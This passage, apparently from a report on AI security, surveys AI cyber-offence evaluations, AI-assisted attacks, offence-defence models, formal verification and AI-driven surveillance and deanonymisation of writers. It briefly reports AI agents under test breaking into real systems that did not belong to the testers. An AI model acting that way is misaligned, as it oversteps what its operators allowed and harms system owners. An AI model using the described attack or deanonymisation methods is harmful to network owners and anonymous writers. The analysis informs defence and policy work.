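Twelve successes in 12 runs imply a true success rate of at least about 74%, again at 95% confidence. According to Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI took five months to build the range, and some newspapers compared the two times, but building a test is a different task from passing it, as Thesis9's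 *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out.

The models' methods surprised AISI as much as their scores did. The models approached the network as a research problem, forming hypotheses, running experiments and making their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its ranges before.

*Zero Energy* only partly fixes the main weakness of the earlier ranges. Its machines have automatic protection, but no security staff or AI system watches for intruders and responds to them. In a real company, an attacker might have to finish before someone notices odd activity and disconnects the machine. In *Zero Energy* a model could work for 40 hours without that risk, so the result doesn't show whether it could stay hidden or keep its access.

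Other features made the range easier than AISI wanted. A set-up mistake gave the models more initial access to internal systems than intended, much as if an earlier intruder had left them a way in. AISI had turned off one of Windows' built-in protections for technical reasons, and the machines lacked the most recent security updates. The network was also small, with no cloud services and no employees. A large company's network would be harder to navigate, but it would also have more forgotten accounts and careless people for an attacker to exploit.

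AISI tested the models without the safeguards that make the public versions refuse many hacking requests, so the results show what the models can do but are weak evidence of what a customer could get from them. AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", since a larger budget or a skilled human partner might improve them. The next version of the range will have separate tests for attacks from outside the network and from a foothold inside it, which should remove the doubt about the head start.

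### OpenAI's "Critical" threshold

Companies use results like these to decide which precautions a model needs. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its rules for dangerous abilities, has a top level called Critical. A model reaches this level in cyber-security if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and build working exploits for them. It also reaches this level if it can plan and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when told only the general aim. A hardened target is a system whose owner has added protections and closed unnecessary ways in.

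On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached this level. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that the model had, the first of its models to do so. GPT-6.2 Astra received the same rating in November.

OpenAI's evidence included the exploit tests and work with human experts on two hardened targets, a browser and an operating system. Astra found previously unknown flaws in both. It combined the browser flaws into an attack that escaped the sandbox and ran commands on the computer. In the operating system, it turned an ordinary user's access into full control.

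This seems to go further than Irregular's tests, in which the browser had no sandbox. Irregular concluded that the abilities it saw "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". Both findings can be true, because the companies used different targets and neither "hardened" nor "many" has an exact meaning. The results on one browser and one operating system are impressive, but by themselves they hardly cover "many" critical systems.

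The case for the second condition has been stronger since December. *Zero Energy* required the models to attack, from start to finish, a network that its builders had tried to secure, and gave them only an objective. AISI said that its results support the Critical rating (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). OpenAI's definition does not mention defenders who respond, so the models can meet the threshold without having faced any. A sceptic could still object that a network without a security team is not hardened in the sense that matters to a bank or an army.

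### How fast the abilities are growing

Testers also estimate time horizons for cyber tasks. AISI measures them on self-contained problems and requires 80% success, a stricter standard than METR's usual 50%. In November 2025 it estimated that horizons were doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised this to 4.7 months, for the period since late 2024. Leaving out any single model kept the estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

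A study by the research firm Lyptus, with ten professional security experts, found slower growth. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports the study's doubling times as 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024. The best models in the study had a horizon of about three hours at 50% success.

Then Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 exceeded both of AISI's trends. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes. Mythos Preview solved all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt, even though AISI limited it to 2.5 million tokens per task, a small fraction of the token budget in the ranges.

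At that point the test could no longer measure the best models. Its longest task takes a human 12 hours, and without the token limit models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a horizon. The human times are also uncertain, because AISI timed experts on only a little over a third of the tasks and used estimates for the rest. AISI could not say whether the jump in April was a one-off or the start of a faster trend.

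*Zero Energy* makes it less likely that the earlier result was a one-off, because two further models cleared a much harder cyber range within eight months. It does not give a new doubling time, because AISI cannot say exactly how much harder the range is. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the range to go unbeaten for a lot longer. For planning around cyber-offence in 2027, a doubling time of 4.7 months is probably a slow estimate.

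### What attackers have done with AI

Real attacks show what criminals and governments choose to do and can afford, often with weaker models than the ones in AISI's tests.

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group had used Claude to run most of a spying campaign against roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies and government agencies. Anthropic judged that the Chinese state sponsored the group. Irregular's *From AI-assisted to AI-orchestrated* calls the campaign the first publicly documented case of a state-backed group relying on an advanced model as a main operator. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, an online summary of research in the field, puts the automated share of the operations at 80–90%.

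That share measures labour rather than success. Targeting 30 organisations does not mean the group got into 30 networks, and people still chose the victims. But Anthropic disclosed the campaign about five months before AISI reported that any model had completed *The Last Ones*. Attackers evidently did not need a model that could finish a whole intrusion alone, because they could divide the work and step in where the model failed.

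AI agents under test have also got into real computer systems that did not belong to the testers, as OpenAI acknowledges.

By the autumn of 2026 the use of AI had spread well beyond one group. On 24 November the NCSC, part of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks across several sectors. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the attackers take software that security professionals wrote to test their clients' defences. They connect it to cheap open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, or to model access bought from illegal resellers. The FBI has warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups use one of these programs, which was also reportedly used in an attack on the European Commission in October.

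According to the NCSC, these attacks exploited no new weaknesses. The programs search more quickly and thoroughly than a human intruder, adjust immediately when an attempt fails, and cost little to run. They are also noisy and so easy to detect, though the NCSC warns that future versions may be stealthier. It thinks ordinary good practice, such as prompt updates and careful control of passwords and keys, would have prevented nearly everything it has seen.

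The noise is consistent with Irregular's finding that GPT-6 Astra was no better than its predecessor at evading detection. But it could also reflect a bias in the NCSC's evidence. The NCSC learns mainly about attacks that somebody noticed, so a quiet intrusion through an unknown flaw would be missing from its reports.

Attackers would have good reasons to keep using old flaws even if better tools existed. Many organisations leave known flaws unrepaired for years, so attackers can get in without finding new ones. The strongest models are also harder to obtain, and AISI found that a leading open-weight model trailed the best closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks.

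AI also changes who can attack. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* notes that agents can now write and run attack scripts on demand, work that used to require training. In RAND's tests, one model also built on another model's progress against the same target, which saved time and money. A company that only partly cleans up after a break-in may therefore be easier to attack again.

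### The British forecast to 2028

The NCSC publishes forecasts as well as incident reports. Its forecasts use a fixed scale of probability terms, also used in other British intelligence assessments, on which "likely" means roughly 55–75% and "highly likely" 80–90%. These terms are much more useful than the "could" and "may" used in most security warnings.

In November 2026 the centre published NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, which looks ahead to 2028. ABC News reports the main judgements from the assessment and from the centre's annual report, which came out at the same time:

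- Britain will likely face AI cyber-attacks on its critical infrastructure by 2028.
- Hostile operations are highly likely to become larger and more efficient as states and criminals use AI.
- Attackers are more likely to use AI to improve and enlarge existing methods than to find entirely new flaws.

A lecture in June had already described the infrastructure threat more narrowly. According to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, the NCSC thought at the time that by 2028 attackers would likely use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale. A typical victim would be a pumping station still running software from 2009.

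The judgement about scale is the safest. In an earlier assessment covering the period to 2027, the NCSC wrote that AI would "almost certainly" continue to make parts of intrusions more effective, and that attacks would become more frequent and intense as a result. The rise since September is consistent with this, but the forecast was easy to get right because it gave no figure for the increase.

The judgement about new flaws looks less secure, because the NCSC made it a month before AISI announced the results of *Zero Energy*, in which models did original security research without help. The zero-days that GPT-6 Astra found in tests do not contradict the judgement, which concerns what attackers will mostly do. The NCSC responded to the *Zero Energy* results with a post, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, which urged organisations to review their risk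 assessments. Its title is much more urgent than the forecast. If open-weight models remain four to seven months behind, criminals could have something close to GPT-6 Astra during 2027, well inside the forecast period. Old flaws may still account for most attacks in 2028 because there are so many of them.

### What has arrived and what has not

By a modest standard, AI systems are already capable of cyber-offence. Models find serious, previously unknown flaws in software that millions of people use, and they can use some of these flaws to gain access to systems. With safeguards off, the best models can take over a small, reasonably well-built network for less than $200 if nobody is monitoring it. Criminals and states already use weaker models against poorly maintained systems.

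No public test has shown a model defeating a competent security team that is looking for it. This is the most important ability models have yet to demonstrate for espionage, where an intruder often wants to stay for months, and Irregular's tests show little sign of progress on it between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. The evidence on industrial equipment is also limited, consisting mainly of three successes on a seven-step simulation. Damaging a real power station, where engineers can switch to manual control, would be much harder.

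AI that could win a war with a single cyber-attack, an example Dafoe gives, remains much further off. Such an attack would have to succeed against many military systems at once, most of which are separate from the internet and from one another. If an attacker had a 90% chance of getting into each of ten such systems, and the attempts were independent, the chance of getting into all ten would be only 35%. A single failure might also warn the victim. The attacker would also need to know beforehand that the plan would work, and tests on a cyber range can't guarantee that for a rival's real network.

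## Whether AI favours attackers or defenders in cyberspace

Defenders can use the same models as intruders, so high scores on hacking tests aren't enough to show that AI will make networks less safe. That also depends on how quickly defenders find weaknesses and whether they repair them.

### What the balance measures

The offence-defence balance is how much an attacker must spend to succeed compared with how much a defender must spend to prevent it. Writers on war have often expressed it as a fixed ratio. If a state needs $3 million worth of forces to overcome $1 million worth of defences, the balance is 3:1, and if that ratio is fixed, $6 million should just overcome $2 million. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) argue in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* that the ratio can change as both sides spend more.

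Garfinkel and Dafoe give the example of a wall along a border. An attacker can go through any gap, so a wall along the whole border is worth far more than twice as much as a wall along half of it. France's fortifications, the Maginot Line, did not extend along the Belgian border, and Germany took advantage of this in the Second World War. Cost was apparently one reason for the gap, so they think France might have done notably better if both countries had doubled their spending.

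The balance also depends on who is attacking whom, and why. A spy who wants to copy one bank's files unnoticed has a harder job than a criminal who will lock the computers of any vulnerable hospital. *You don't understand the offense-defense balance*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that technologies have no inherent balance and that their effects depend largely on strategy and politics.

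### The flaw-finding model

Garfinkel and Dafoe apply their argument to zero-days. Suppose a piece of software has N flaws. The attacker finds A of them, and the defender finds D and repairs them. If the two searches are independent, the attacker can expect to hold this many unrepaired flaws:

A × (N − D) ÷ N

Suppose there are 100 flaws and both sides have equally good tools, so that each finds any given flaw with probability p. The attacker finds 100p flaws and the defender misses a share 1 − p of those, which leaves 100p(1 − p) flaws that only the attacker has found. That is 9 flaws at p = 0.1, 25 at p = 0.5 and 9 at p = 0.9. Better tools therefore help the attacker until each side finds half the flaws, and help the defender after that.

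When attackers and defenders both find few flaws, they mostly find different ones, so the defender has repaired hardly any of the flaws the attacker found. When both find nearly all of them, the attacker knows about few that the defender has missed. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling.

Missile defence is an exception to this pattern. In a simple model where each interceptor has an 80% chance of stopping the missile it is aimed at, on average two of ten missiles get past ten interceptors, and 20 of 100 get past 100. When both sides spend more, the attacker keeps benefiting, because interceptors would probably get in one another's way before they could form a solid barrier. Software is more promising for defenders because it has a finite number of flaws, and attackers can't use a repaired flaw against any updated machine.

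The model assumes that the two searches are independent, that nobody adds new flaws and that twice the effort finds twice as many flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe found that reasonable changes to these assumptions leave the basic pattern intact, though some matter a good deal. Automated tools may tend to find the same flaws, which would help the defender. If each side finds 50 of 100 flaws and 40 of those are the same, the attacker holds only 10 unrepaired flaws, instead of the 25 expected from independent searches. But developers keep writing new code with new flaws, so to win in the long run, defenders have to find most flaws faster than developers introduce them.

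Counting flaws may also make defenders look safer than they are, because an attacker sometimes needs only one. If each side finds 99% of the 100 flaws, the attacker in the model still has a 63% chance of finding at least one that the defender missed. Both sides would have to find 99.9% for that chance to fall below 10%. Layers of protection help because they force an attacker to combine several flaws.

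### Machines that nobody updates

In the model, a flaw is gone once the defender finds it, but a patch protects only the machines whose owners install it. If 30% of machines never receive updates, the attacker can attack those machines through any flaw he has found, even if the defender has found it too.

| Chance that each side finds a flaw | Usable flaws on updated machines | Usable flaws on the other 30% | Average over all machines |
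|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 | 10 | 9.3 |
| 0.5 | 25 | 50 | 32.5 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 90 | 33.3 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 100 | 30 |

The average number of usable flaws per machine peaks at about 36, when each side finds roughly 71% of the flaws, and then hardly falls. Even when defenders find everything, attackers can use all 100 flaws on nearly a third of the machines. The table also understates the attackers' advantage, because they can compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaws an update fixed. If they do this for every update, the neglected machines have 75 usable flaws at p = 0.5 rather than 50.

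*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), on organisations that lag behind in security, makes the same objection in general terms. Garfinkel and Dafoe's result matters in practice only if companies invest in defence. Better AI could therefore make a well-run bank safer while leaving a badly run hospital exposed to more and more flaws.

The best-maintained software is probably still at the stage where better tools favour attackers. New models have found thousands of serious flaws in programs that experts had already examined for years, so earlier searches had evidently missed a great deal. This is one reason to take seriously Bengio and colleagues' worry that a tool built for defence may shift the balance towards attackers.

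### Slow repairs and old equipment

The cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States) issued a joint warning, *The AI shift in cyber risk*, on 22 June 2026. Their heads wrote that advanced AI would fundamentally transform both attack and defence, and that "the timeline is not years, it is months." They expected AI to improve defence "over time", but said it was already shortening the time between a flaw's discovery and its use in an attack. They were especially concerned about industrial and other operational systems, which often go a long time between updates.

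Faster discovery of software flaws creates work for defenders even when the discoverer is friendly. The Record, a security news site, reports that the NCSC has warned of a "patch wave", in which new flaws are found faster than most organisations can fix them. Organisations have to test each update and schedule its installation, often on machines that are in use.

So far software makers have kept up better than this suggests. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reported in September that they had issued patches at record rates since the Five Eyes warning, and that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. The NCSC has since reported the marked rise in AI-assisted attacks, which weakens the second point. The first point concerns only the supply of patches, and a larger supply does not protect the 30% of machines in the example.

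Old equipment is a harder problem because its maker may no longer issue updates. In *Cyber chief*, the NCSC in November blamed "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organisations with longstanding weaknesses that AI could uncover. A water company may keep a control computer for 20 years because it still works and replacing it would mean shutting down the pumps.

Cheap code review can solve part of the defenders' problem. AISI spent $168 on a full simulated attack on a small network, and the owner of a real network could pay about as much to find its weaknesses. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, which introduces joint work with the NCSC, lists hardening systems and detecting threats better among the ways AI can help defenders. Organisations that cannot afford a team of security researchers might benefit most.

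But a review only finds the flaw. If the manufacturer of a control computer has gone out of business, the owner still has to replace the computer or cut it off from other networks. The Five Eyes cyber security agencies recommend isolating systems that don't need to be exposed. Cheap review is therefore much more useful for software that somebody still maintains than for unsupported equipment, where it mainly helps the owner decide what to disconnect first.

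### Chismon's argument

Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, gave a different reason to expect attackers to gain. His September 2026 NCSC blog post, *One does not simply defend agentically*, begins with security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that attackers face only technical problems and defenders only political ones.

An attacker's agent usually gets a clear signal of success, because the exploit either works or doesn't, and this suits automated tools. Defensive work often has no equivalent signal, since a quiet month may mean that the defences held or that nobody noticed the intruder. Many of the obstacles to defence aren't technical. Heaton (2026), in *Why AI defence will not cancel out AI attackers*, repeats some of the NCSC's examples, such as getting money to replace an old server, or approval for a firewall change when nobody is sure what it might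 break.

Mistakes also do more harm to defenders than to attackers. If an attacker's agent makes 10,000 attempts and fails at 99% of them, it has still broken in 100 times. But if a defender's agent makes 10,000 changes to a live network and gets 99.9% of them right, it may have caused ten outages. Chismon points out that a botched defence that stops the company's computers may look to some directors much like an attack, except that they can hold the defender to account. A person therefore has to weigh each risky action and answer for it, which slows the defence to human speed.

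By Martin's account, Chismon suggests that defenders start using agents for low-risk work, such as summarising threat reports for human analysts. The NCSC suggests judging the risk of automating an action by its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. By most of these measures, blocking one suspicious laptop for ten minutes is much less risky than changing the settings of every machine in a hospital. The NCSC is also building Cyber Shield, a system of agents meant to find and fix weaknesses across government networks and critical infrastructure, but Chismon acknowledges that nobody yet knows how to make autonomous defensive actions safe enough.

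This is the strongest argument that AI favours attackers, because better models alone won't remove the obstacle. But it applies to some attackers more than others. A criminal with thousands of possible victims can tolerate failure, while a spy who sets off an alarm may lose access that took months to gain. The argument also applies more to running networks than to writing software, because a developer can let an agent attack and repair a copy of a program without disrupting customers, then check whether the exploit still works.

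### Proofs that software is safe

Formal verification would give defenders a much clearer signal of success. An engineer writes an exact statement of what a program must or must never do, such as "this program never reads memory outside its own area". A person or an AI system then constructs a mathematical proof that the program meets the statement for every input the statement covers, and a separate program checks each step. Unlike testing, a proof also covers inputs that nobody has tried.

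Such proofs used to take too much work for most software. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, an October 2026 report from Anthropic, describes a project with its partner Theorem. Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, which are pieces of code that many programs share. In some cases Claude first had to repair bugs it had found.

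Proofs can also catch bugs that an AI reviewer misses. Category Labs' *Finding bugs that frontier models miss* describes how the company verified critical parts of the Monad blockchain and found bugs that Claude Opus 4.8 had overlooked. Galois' *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* argues that if AI makes proofs cheap enough, security may no longer depend on racing to fix the next flaw. Galois is a formal-methods firm with an interest in saying this, but the reasoning fits Garfinkel and Dafoe's model. Code review makes attackers and defenders alike more likely to find a flaw, whereas a proof removes a whole class of flaws and so leaves fewer for attackers to find.

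A proof covers only the property that somebody wrote down. For example, one result from Anthropic and Theorem shows that single-threaded test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. That guarantee doesn't cover larger inputs or mistakes in a program's rules about who may see what.

Program size also limits formal verification. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* suggests verifying widely used programs of fewer than 200,000 lines as a lower-risk investment, with definite plans for getting people to adopt the verified versions. It recommends other measures for larger programs and shorter deadlines.

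Many intrusions don't need a software flaw. When models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests in the summer of 2026, most of them got in by basic means, including the reuse of exposed passwords or keys. Proving that a software library has no flaws would not have stopped them. A RUSI commentary predicts that if both sides have comparable tools for finding flaws, the advantage will move to areas where people still add something, such as operations against physical equipment or the use of insiders.

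### What practitioners expect

The survey by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues had an optional part on cyber-security, which 42 people answered, most of them specialists in the field. When asked which defensive abilities AI was most likely to improve in the next five years, 81% chose all of them, and 88% expected the gains to be significant or transformational.

Even so, 57% expected AI to favour attackers, at least at first. Their main worries were that attacks would come faster than defenders could respond (70% put this among their top three), that less skilled people would be able to attack (68%) and that there would be too many attacks to handle (57%). Several wrote that ordinary neglect was a greater danger than new methods. One named water, rural power and municipal systems as the highest-risk targets.

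The answers also support Chismon's caution about agents. None of the respondents was highly confident that people could rein in an AI system once it had gone beyond its assigned task on a network, and 48% said that this would depend entirely on how the operators had built the system.

The majority for attackers is thin, at about 24 of the 42 people who chose to answer this part of the survey. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of 15 percentage points. The survey also closed in mid-July, before OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra as Critical and before Anthropic and Theorem published their proofs. But the flaw-finding model and the Five Eyes warning also suggest that attackers gain first, and on neglected machines their advantage could last as long as the machines remain in use.

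### How to tell if the balance is turning

The number of patches is a poor measure of the balance between attackers and defenders, because it rises both when defenders are catching up and when the software turns out to be worse than anyone thought. The number of attacks isn't much better, because attacks can become rarer when criminals fear arrest, or more common when more people try, without any change in how hard it is to break in. *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”* similarly argues that deaths in war do not measure the balance.

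A better test is to search the same program with each new generation of models, after the program's developers have fixed every flaw the previous generation found. If the number of serious flaws found per $1,000 of computing keeps falling, defenders are probably past the peak of the curve.

Researchers could also measure overlap, as Garfinkel and Dafoe suggest, by giving the same code to two teams with different tools and comparing the flaws they find. Suppose one team finds 60 flaws, the other finds 50, and 30 are on both lists. If the searches are independent, the program has about 60 × 50 ÷ 30 = 100 flaws, of which the teams together have found 80. If the tools tend to find the same flaws, the true total is higher, but a defender with similar tools will also have found more of the flaws an attacker knows about.

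The key measure of unpatched systems is the share of machines still vulnerable on the day a working exploit appears. An average repair time could hide the problem if many companies update within hours and a few take months. The share would have to be measured separately for hospitals, water companies and other groups that tend to fall behind.

The most direct measurement would be the cost of a successful intrusion against a network with active defenders. AISI's $168 figure is for a network without them. Testers could give a defending team its own AI agents and a fixed budget, then double both sides' budgets. If attackers then succeed less often, extra spending favours defence at that level of spending. Defenders should also lose points for every service they knock out, since otherwise their agents could act more freely than Chismon says real defenders can.

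## Surveillance: from collecting data to understanding it

A government can usually get its citizens' messages without hacking anyone, by ordering a phone company to hand them over. It can also buy location records from a broker. In the twentieth century, it was harder to have people go through the material and work out what it meant than to collect it.

Surveillance is the systematic observation of people to understand or control what they do. It has four steps, and AI has affected some more than others.

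| Step | What the watcher does | What usually limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting | Obtains messages, recordings, pictures or location data | Encryption, streets without cameras, laws |
| Identifying | Links the material to a particular person | Blurred pictures, false names |
| Interpreting | Works out what the person thinks, does or plans | The number of people who can read and listen |
| Acting | Warns, arrests or restricts the person | Staff, mistakes and the loyalty of officials |

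### Watching East Germany by hand

East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had 91,015 full-time employees by 1988, according to the Stasi Records Archive. Another 189,000 unofficial collaborators informed on others under false names. DW's *Citizen Spies* (2008) puts the population at 16 million, which makes one watcher for every 57 inhabitants.

Much of the Stasi's surveillance work was clerical. In hidden rooms at 15 sorting offices, staff in postal uniforms filtered all of East Germany's letters by set criteria, according to the Stasi-Mediathek, an online collection of the ministry's documents. From the 1970s the Stasi increasingly used machines to open and reseal envelopes, but an officer still had to read the letters. The surviving records fill 111 kilometres of shelves. The Stasi Records Archive's *About the archives* mentions informers' reports, summaries of tapped conversations and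 12 kilometres of file cards from about 5,700 separate indexes. Finding everything the ministry knew about one person must often have been slow.

The Stasi could not have read everything, although the archive describes the result as total surveillance. Suppose each East German produced 10,000 words a day in speech and writing. Someone reading 250 words a minute for eight hours would read 120,000 words, or one day's output from 12 people. If all the full-time staff had done nothing else, they could have covered about 1.1 million people, or 7% of the population.

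Informers made up for some of this. An informer who belonged to a church group already knew who was speaking and could usually tell a joke from a plan, so one person collected the remarks, identified the speakers and interpreted what they meant. Software that has only the text must infer that context from the words.

### What it costs to read everything

Language models have greatly reduced the cost of reading. Take a country in which 100 million people each produce 10,000 words a day, or about 13,000 tokens. At a price of $0.10 per million tokens, a model could read all of it for

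100,000,000 × 13,000 ÷ 1,000,000 × $0.10 = $130,000 a day.

That price is hypothetical, and a careful reading by a leading model costs far more. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol judge whether each of thousands of documents was written by a person or an AI system. At standard prices, this cost $27 per 1,000 documents averaging 751 words each. At that rate, reading the whole country's words would cost about $36 million a day.

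| Way of reading 100 million people's words | Cost per day | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Model at $0.10 per million tokens | $130,000 | $47 million |
| GPT-6.1 Sol at the rate above | $36 million | $13 billion |
| Model at $0.10 for everything, then GPT-6.1 Sol for 1% | $490,000 | $180 million |
| People at $5 an hour | $333 million | $122 billion |

The GPT-6.1 Sol figure is probably too high for surveillance, because it includes the cost of detailed instructions and a written explanation with quotations, whereas a censor might need only a yes or no. A government could also run an open-weight model on its own computers. The two-stage method is the most realistic of the four, and many states could afford it, but anything the cheaper model missed would never reach the better one.

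This calculation leaves out the work of getting access to the data. A government can't read encrypted messages without getting into a phone or persuading a company to help, and it has to record and transcribe speech before a model can read it. Storing text costs little because a trillion words take up about six terabytes, which fits on one large hard drive. Sound and video need far more space.

Mistakes and follow-up are likely to cost more than storage. Suppose that 10,000 of the 100 million people are organising banned opposition groups, and that a model flags 90% of them and 1% of everybody else. It flags 9,000 organisers and about a million other people, so fewer than one flag in 100 is correct. If a first check takes one officer a day, a force as large as the Stasi's full-time staff would need 11 days to check everyone flagged. For half of the flags to be correct, the model could wrongly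 flag only about one in 11,000 non-organisers.

### Putting a name to a face

The US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the best-known tests of face recognition. In a one-to-one test, a program decides whether two pictures show the same person, as a passport gate does. In a one-to-many test, it searches a database for a face, as police do when they have a picture but no name.

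With good photographs, the best programs have missed only one or two faces in a thousand for several years. In early 2023 the French company Idemia missed 0.12% of faces in a test with 12 million police mugshots (Biometric Update, *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test*). The Japanese company NEC had a miss rate of 0.15% (ID Tech Wire, *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art*, 2024). Accuracy on visa photographs has had more room to improve. In August 2026 Idemia reported that it had cut its errors on them by more than 40% since its 2025 entry (ID Tech Wire, *IDEMIA reports top placements in latest NIST face recognition tests*, 2026).

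Mugshots are an easy case for face recognition because the subject faces the camera in decent light. NIST (2020) warned that low error rates depend on good pictures of cooperative people, and that accuracy falls with webcam images and with "wild" ones, taken without the subject's help. A year earlier, NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* had attributed the remaining errors to ageing, injury and poor image quality, and noted that some matches need human judgement. Images from a street camera that films faces from above at dusk are much closer to the hard cases than to mugshots.

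A larger database also produces more false matches. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* covers a one-to-one test in which a program ranked 112th out of more than 350 failed to match 1.08% of genuine pairs of border photographs. The program was set to allow one false match per million comparisons of different people. At that setting, a search of 12 million faces would return about 12 strangers. A stricter setting would return fewer strangers but miss more of the people the police are looking for.

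Recognition errors matter less in tracking than in a single search. If each camera misses a man's face 30% of the time, and the misses are independent, five cameras will all miss him only 0.24% of the time. The misses are not independent if he wears a mask. A dense network of mediocre cameras may therefore follow ordinary people well but fail against the few who try to avoid it.

### Putting a name to a piece of writing

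Identifying anonymous writers used to take hours of skilled work, which protected them. That protection is disappearing for those who have published a lot under their own names.

In April 2026 the journalist Kelsey Piper gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 a 125-word passage from an unpublished draft, and it named her as the most likely author. It also identified her from a school progress report and a college application essay that she had written 15 years earlier (Piper, *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, 2026). A Semafor journalist repeated the test successfully with a passage from his own 2019 book (Semafor, *AI tools are making online anonymity increasingly difficult*, 2026), but this is weaker evidence because the model may have seen the book in training.

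Desai and colleagues then tested this ability on a large scale by giving models one text at a time, with no web access and no list of possible authors. Claude Fable 5.2 named the right person for 55% of 15,136 anonymous reviews of papers submitted to a machine-learning conference in 2020. Neither the reviews nor their authors' names had been public, so the model could not have memorised the answers. It also identified the username behind 31% of recent Reddit comments, and 69% for very active commenters.

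When Fable 5.2 reported a confidence of 25% or more on recent public texts, it was right 87% of the time. An investigator could therefore ignore its less confident answers and follow up the rest.

A model's ability to identify who wrote a text depends heavily on how much of that person's writing it has seen. Claude Opus 5.5 failed to identify the author of any of 91 stories by writers unfamiliar to it. Piper likewise found that Claude could not name friends of hers who had published little. But when she gave it a friend's messages from a private chat group, it guessed two other members of the group. A secret police force that relied on such guesses might arrest a friend of the person who wrote the text.

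Governments have advantages that these tests mostly left out. A government investigating a leaked memo usually has a list of the officials who could have written it, and samples of their writing. When Desai and colleagues gave Fable 5.2 the conference's public list of 3,672 reviewers, its accuracy on a sample of 2,000 reviews rose from 55% to 76%. They didn't test it with writing samples, which would presumably help most with people who have published nothing. Writers can ask an AI system to rephrase their text, but this only partly hides their identity, because the content still contains clues.

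### Linking accounts and inferring traits

What people write about can identify them even when their style does not. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents summaries of what 338 people had posted on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, and let the agents search the web. The agents named 226 people correctly and 25 wrongly, and gave no answer for nearly all the rest. Each attempt cost $1 to $4, so a government could try a million accounts for a few million dollars.

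These people were easier to find than most. They had all linked their accounts to their LinkedIn profiles, though the researchers removed the links and other direct identifiers before the test. A dissident who has been careful for years would leave fewer clues.

Lermen and colleagues also built a cheaper method for matching accounts against a large database. A model summarises each account, a search finds profiles with similar summaries, and a stronger model compares the best candidates and gives a confidence rating. When set so that 99% of its matches were correct, the method linked 45.1% of Hacker News accounts to the right LinkedIn profile, compared with 0.1% for an older statistical technique.

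In that test every account had a match somewhere in the database, which is rarely true in practice. The share of answers that are right depends on how common matches are:

precision = πT ÷ (πT + πM + (1 − π)F)

Here π is the share of accounts with a match in the database. The method links a share T of these accounts to the right person and a share M to the wrong person. It also links a share F of the accounts without a match to somebody. Lermen and colleagues estimated that even if only one account in 10,000 had a match, their method could find at least 9% of the matches with 90% precision.

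For that to be true, F would have to be about one in a million or lower. The researchers tested only 5,000 accounts without a match, so the estimate depends on the method having made no mistakes on them. One mistake would have put precision at about 4%. The method may be as good as they suggest, but a test of this size can't show that it would work on a whole population.

Models can infer people's personal traits without finding their names. Lermen and colleagues cite work by Staab and colleagues in which models inferred people's location, occupation and income from ordinary text. They also describe AutoProfiler, a 2025 system by Du and colleagues in which four AI agents together extract sensitive attributes from pseudonymous accounts with 85–92% accuracy. In a survey by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, 87% of national security practitioners agreed that AI can infer sensitive information from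 openly available data.

None of these experiments tested whether a model can tell that someone is planning a protest. Intentions are harder for researchers to check than an author's name or home town, because plans change and many people who talk about a strike never join one. Models can now clearly read on a national scale and identify many writers, but there is much less evidence that they can recognise intentions.

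### Documented use in China and in democracies

China's purchases are unusually well documented because its finance ministry keeps a database of government contracts. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues found 28,023 contracts between public security bodies and companies that make face-recognition AI. In one contract from August 2018, a city police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that had to cover at least 30 million people.

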